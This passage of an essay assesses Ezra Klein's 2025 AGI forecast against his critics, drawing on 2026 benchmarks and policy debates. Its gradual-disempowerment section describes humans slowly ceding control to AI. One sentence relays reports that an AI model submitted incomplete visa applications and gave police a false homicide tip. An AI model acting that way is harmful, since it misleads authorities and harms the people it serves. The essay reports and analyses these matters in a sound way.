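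Klein's gradual approach also seems odd given his timeline. If AGI was due by March 2028, there was little time to practice. The two are consistent only if the worst dangers come well after AGI, as Klein seems to think they will. He doubted a fast takeoff because the world has "way too much friction," and he thought the most plausible danger, a slow loss of control to AI, might take 20, 30 or 40 years, though possibly less. Yudkowsky thinks there may be no such delay, which is probably the main reason they disagree about a halt.

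### A public agenda and a nuclear model

In 2026 Klein gave more space to the politics of AI. In April he interviewed Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York. *People are beginning to sour on AI (and how!)* (2026) quotes Klein's introduction, which shows his interest in who was paying for the attack ads against Bores. The money came from a super PAC whose largest donors included co-founders of OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir. Klein's reporting on the industry's influence was useful, but it didn't amount to a policy.

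On May 31 he published his most detailed agenda, in a column called "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands." According to a summary that Claude wrote for the blog post *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), he proposed:

- a publicly controlled AI model near the frontier
- subsidized computing power for universities and public agencies
- guaranteed government purchases of AI-driven solutions to public problems, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the federal program for Covid vaccines
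- AI that helps people use government services
- new public datasets, like the Protein Data Bank that made AI's success in protein folding possible

By then Klein had an AI policy, but he was trying to secure AI's benefits, and he complained that the public conversation had focused almost entirely on preventing harm. A safety advocate might reply that this conversation hasn't prevented much harm. A public model would at least free one developer from the pressure to satisfy investors, although it could also add another competitor to the race that worried him.

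The call for stricter regulation came from a guest, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before resigning that fall with an essay in *The Atlantic*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his line that the company "has thrived by trial and error." *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that he wanted the release of advanced models to involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning."

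Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, recommended Klein's interview with Robinson. Marshall distrusts both AI's boosters and those who predict doom, and he had been looking for a reliable narrator. Robinson seemed to be one. He wasn't a programmer, he had joined OpenAI in 2023 with a skepticism much like Marshall's, and three years there had convinced him that he couldn't rule out the catastrophic risks. Marshall thought that regulating AI like nuclear power or aviation was "eminently reasonable." He argued that the policy response would be much the same whether the danger lay in the technology or in reckless companies.

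He found some of the conversation "a bit precious." He suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions, and he heard them in how both men discussed "intelligence" and "rogue behavior." He also thought that alignment, the effort to make AI behave in line with human values, was badly underdeveloped as an idea and perhaps impossible. If he is right, the case for regulation may be stronger, since companies couldn't rely on alignment to make their products safe.

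Robinson proposed the nuclear model, and Klein had reasons to be wary of it. On The Last Invention he had called nuclear energy "way overregulated." He blamed accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which frightened people into regulating too heavily, and he warned that the same could happen with AI if governments did too little at first. So he might well support careful rules before a disaster without wanting the ones nuclear power got. Having Robinson on the show doesn't amount to an endorsement either, because at almost the same time Klein published an interview with Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a much more ordinary technology.

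### The button and gradual disempowerment

Klein's column of October 18, 2026, "Would You Press This Button?", was about the slow loss of control he had described the previous December. As Fondacaro recounts it, the column imagines a button that would bring new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In exchange, China would get so far ahead that people would barely understand the world they lived in and could never take back control. China stands for AI in the parable.

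Fondacaro calls Klein's answer "a troubled maybe-not." Klein's most vivid example was his father, a mathematician who had seen OpenAI's systems solve the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Klein drew on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama to argue that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity." He also thought human control depended on human comprehension. He knew that most people already can't explain an M.R.I. machine, but some people can.

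His term for the process was "gradual disempowerment," the loss of human control through many small, individually reasonable decisions to hand matters to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues had developed the idea in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has to give them some attention. It would have less reason to if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favor of replacing more people, and anyone who refused to go along would lose out to those who did. None of this requires an AI that seeks power. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026),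 in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem."

Fondacaro, who has worked in law and psychology and is not a safety advocate, thought Klein had misidentified the problem. He argued that society controls M.R.I. machines through regulation, licensing, liability and professional norms, not through individuals' understanding of them. He also thought that losing a place at the frontier of knowledge is mainly a problem for the few people who had one. Most people never have, he argued, and their sense of autonomy depends much more on whether they have a real say at work, in school and in public institutions.

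He also doubted that people would stop learning. He cited a study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players over 71 years, which found that their decisions improved significantly after AI surpassed them and that they played more novel moves. This is good evidence that people can learn from a superior machine, but weaker evidence about whether they will keep control. A company's managers might have to hand their decisions over to AI to keep their jobs, while Go players don't have to hand over their games.

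Fondacaro is right that institutions can govern things their members don't fully understand. A regulator can judge a drug by its trial results even if nobody is sure how it works. But the regulator still needs people who can tell whether the trial was run honestly. If only an AI could check another AI's work, the institution would be relying on the technology it was supposed to control. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions may stop listening to people they no longer need. Giving people a real say would help, but someone would have to protect that say from competitors who did better without it.

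Fondacaro also says that Klein has a blind spot about markets. That may be a fair criticism of the column, but ten months earlier Klein had told The Last Invention that the alignment problem was "first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations." He said companies and countries would try to beat each other first and worry about humanity second, even when their leaders cared deeply about safety. If he is right, age checks and better testing would leave most of the problem in place. He proposed nothing in that interview that would change what the competitors stand to gain.

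## Where the critics and Klein disagree, and what the evidence shows

Most of the complaints about Klein depend on whether his AGI forecast was reasonable. His window runs from March 2027 to March 2028, so as of December 2026 the forecast has neither failed nor succeeded. But AI has changed a great deal in the 21 months since he made it, and some of those changes help show who was closer.

### Was the timeline reasonable?

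The answer depends partly on which definition is used. Klein's sources had in mind a system that could do basically anything a person does behind a computer, but better, which is a higher standard than Buchanan's. AI that matched an ordinary office worker at nearly everything would meet Buchanan's definition but not theirs. AI that beat every mathematician but could do little else would meet neither.

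The most striking progress has been in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Lean's community verified it. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. The skeptics had stressed how often AI forecasts come true late or never, but this proof came about nine years earlier than those forecasters expected.

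Forecasting is a better test of breadth, because no computer can check a prediction when a bot makes it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily have produced. In the first quarter of 2025, when Klein was hearing from his sources, the bots trailed by 17.7 points. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. So the bots forecast about as well as skilled humans, which is all Buchanan's definition requires, but not yet better than the best humans.

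The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding, reporting that language models had not equaled its own forecasters in client work, though the sample was small. It also cites the "large margin" by which Metaculus's professionals had been winning, but that margin had disappeared by that summer's contest.

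The evidence on reliability, which bears directly on Marcus's argument, is more mixed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models got 96 to 98 percent right. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a group's four variants four times, and the top five averaged 85.8 percent.

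Small error rates add up quickly under that rule. A model that was right 97 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). The models did better because their errors clustered, so they got some questions wrong repeatedly and most questions right every time. Even so, a company that wants to hand over a task without checking the results would care much more about the 86 percent than the 97.

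Some of the errors are the kind Marcus predicted. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. But 73 percent were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. The best model also scored 98.3 percent for consistency on mathematical and symbolic questions, though these were much simpler than the 20-digit multiplication Marcus wrote about, so the score doesn't refute his example.

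People also made mistakes. Individuals working without tools correctly answered 90.8 percent of the original questions, one from each group, on a single try. The top models scored higher, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that most of their human testers could solve and that some earlier model had failed. On one candidate question about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty, which shows that humans would also fail a standard of never making things up. Nobody asked people the same questions 16 times, so the study doesn't show whether they are more consistent than AI.

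Current forecasts of AGI differ widely. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the latest survey of a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, whose median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee. The survey used a strict definition, under which AI had to outperform experts in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The panel also answered in April and May, before the Riemann proof.

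It was therefore reasonable to present a short timeline to the public as a possibility in March 2025, and it looks more plausible now. The word "probably" was harder to justify, because informed people's estimates still differ by more than two decades, even after 21 months in which much of the evidence shifted toward Klein's view.

### What Marcus says now

Marcus has not changed his position on when AGI will arrive. In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus doubted Musk's claim that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The capability Musk described is close to what Klein's sources meant by AGI, and his deadline falls within the period Klein gave for its arrival. Marcus said he had offered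 to bet Musk a million dollars and got no response.

As evidence, he pointed to ten challenges he had set for AI at the end of 2024, of which he thought it had solved "approximately zero." Ordinary people could meet some of the challenges, but only exceptional people could meet the others. AI's failure on the harder ones counts against Musk but not against Buchanan's definition, since most people would fail them too.

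Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean AGI had arrived. If it had, he argued, nobody would have needed Alpöge, who guided the work for months. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't carry over to much else. He also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages.

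Marcus mainly argued that Claude could check its work using Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing like them. Yudkowsky drew a frightening conclusion from much the same premise. He thought the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," including improving AI. They agree that the method works where answers can be checked, but disagree about how often that is possible. The forecasting results count somewhat against Marcus, because bots caught up with professionals on questions whose answers could only be checked later.

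Marcus's argument about what AGI requires is also in tension with his expectation of a long wait. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 interview, he argued that pure language models will never reach AGI and need symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) alongside neural networks. He said the big companies had quietly begun adding them, for example in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Lean is a symbolic system too. If the labs are now building the hybrids he recommended, the failure of pure scaling is a weaker reason to expect a long wait. AGI could then arrive sooner than he expects, even if he is right about what it requires.

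### Does capability bring rapid social change?

A critic can accept everything AI has done in mathematics and still think Klein exaggerated what would follow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published six weeks after the Buchanan episode. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

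Their argument about speed goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable.
2. Companies turn those methods into products that people can use.
3. People and organizations decide to adopt the products, and use spreads through the economy.
4. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the large effects come only at the end. Faster invention therefore doesn't bring equally fast social change, which the authors expect to take decades.

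Klein's own example of drug trials, which need patients and time however good the molecules are, fits this well.

Software is a harder case for the theory because it has few physical obstacles, but something similar seems to be happening there. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study that found coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because a human review "bottleneck" had absorbed the gains. Companies have reason to keep the reviewers. The same page links to Anthropic's account of its own models submitting incomplete visa applications on a government website and giving the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

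Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where it assumes that the limits on how fast AI is adopted will stay fixed. People are slow to review code, but a sufficiently reliable AI could review it too and, unlike electricity, could help a company plan how to reorganize around the new tools. For now, the consistency figures in *Humanity's First Exam* support Narayanan and Kapoor, since a tool that fails unpredictably needs someone to watch it. If models became reliable enough to check each other's work, adoption could speed up a lot.

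Narayanan discussed the theory on The Ezra Klein Show on October 9, 2026, in an episode titled "Intelligence Isn't Power." In the episode description, the show called the essay "extremely influential" and asked whether AI is an "alien mind" that makes historical analogies useless, or is close enough to past revolutionary technologies that they offer a road map. Inviting Narayanan partly answers Marcus's complaint that Klein ignored the other side, although the interview came 19 months after the forecast.

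Klein had already rejected a fast takeoff, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, so he was closer to them on speed than his critics might expect. They disagree more about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to stay in charge, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Klein's column about the button, published nine days after the interview, describes people handing over control a little at a time. Slow adoption doesn't rule that out, and may make it harder to notice. Much depends on whether the people supervising AI could still reject its recommendations or would only sign off on them.

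Economic data partly support the skeptics. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI had so far barely affected the economy. He cited a Bloomberg comment that the San Francisco Fed's new estimates of total factor productivity (the growth that extra labor and capital don't explain) were "not pretty" compared with those from the dot-com years.

Weak productivity is consistent with the normal-technology view, but it can't settle the question alone. National productivity also depends on interest rates, investment and many other factors, and companies may spend heavily on a technology for years before it makes them more productive. Layoff counts wouldn't settle the question either, because a company can use AI to avoid hiring without laying anyone off.

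A more basic problem with using the figures against Klein is that he predicted AGI for 2027 or 2028, so both he and Narayanan would expect AI to have little economic effect in 2026. Their predictions differ only for later years. If AI that meets Buchanan's definition arrives and productivity growth stays ordinary for another decade, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about what matters most to the public.

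### How far should a journalist trust insiders?

Klein did consider his sources' motives. *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*, a blog post about the Buchanan episode, quotes him pointing out that Buchanan was "not being paid by the big A.I. labs" to say the technology was coming. But a source with no financial stake may still be uninformed, which was Marcus's worry about officials. Lab researchers have a financial stake, but they see new models early. David Robinson, who had left OpenAI, had some of that inside knowledge and less financial incentive.

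A forecaster's incentives are a reason to check a forecast, but they don't prove it false. Musk's record shows why checking matters. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus notes that Musk's latest prediction mostly moves the date back. But people with no obvious stake were badly wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. Skeptics can also have stakes and still be right. Good Judgment has forecasting clients to keep, and Marcus has spent 25 years arguing that the industry is on the wrong track.

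The outcome also won't show whether Klein reported the forecast well. If a system meets Buchanan's definition in June 2027, Klein will have been right, but his case to listeners in 2025 will still have rested mainly on what a self-selected group told him and one good report from Deep Research. If no such system exists by March 2028, he may still have been reasonable, because something with a 60 percent chance fails to happen four times in ten. Klein gave no percentage, so even a long series of such forecasts would be hard to score.

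Lee raises a similar problem with Benaich's prediction, because Benaich doesn't define AGI. But the *State of AI Report* does grade its own predictions. Of the ten from the year before, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Klein's listeners had no such record for his sources, most of whom he didn't name.

Klein did not need to agree with Marcus to report fairly in March 2025. He usefully told listeners how far his sources' estimates had moved. He could also have told them how many of those sources worked for AI companies, what the sources had seen, and which part of their estimates was extrapolation. He could have said roughly how likely he thought AGI was and what evidence by 2028 would show he was wrong.

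Klein could also have quoted a named opponent, such as Gary Marcus. Fortune's list of his articles, *Gary Marcus*, includes one from February 19, 2025, two weeks before the episode came out, arguing that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. A sentence on the range of expert opinion would also have helped. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of experts, briefly reports that every group had shortened its estimates, that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion although many disagreed, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

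None of this would have weakened Klein's warning much. A government should prepare for a technology this important if it has a one-in-five chance of arriving within three years, and Klein could have made that case without telling listeners that his sources were right.
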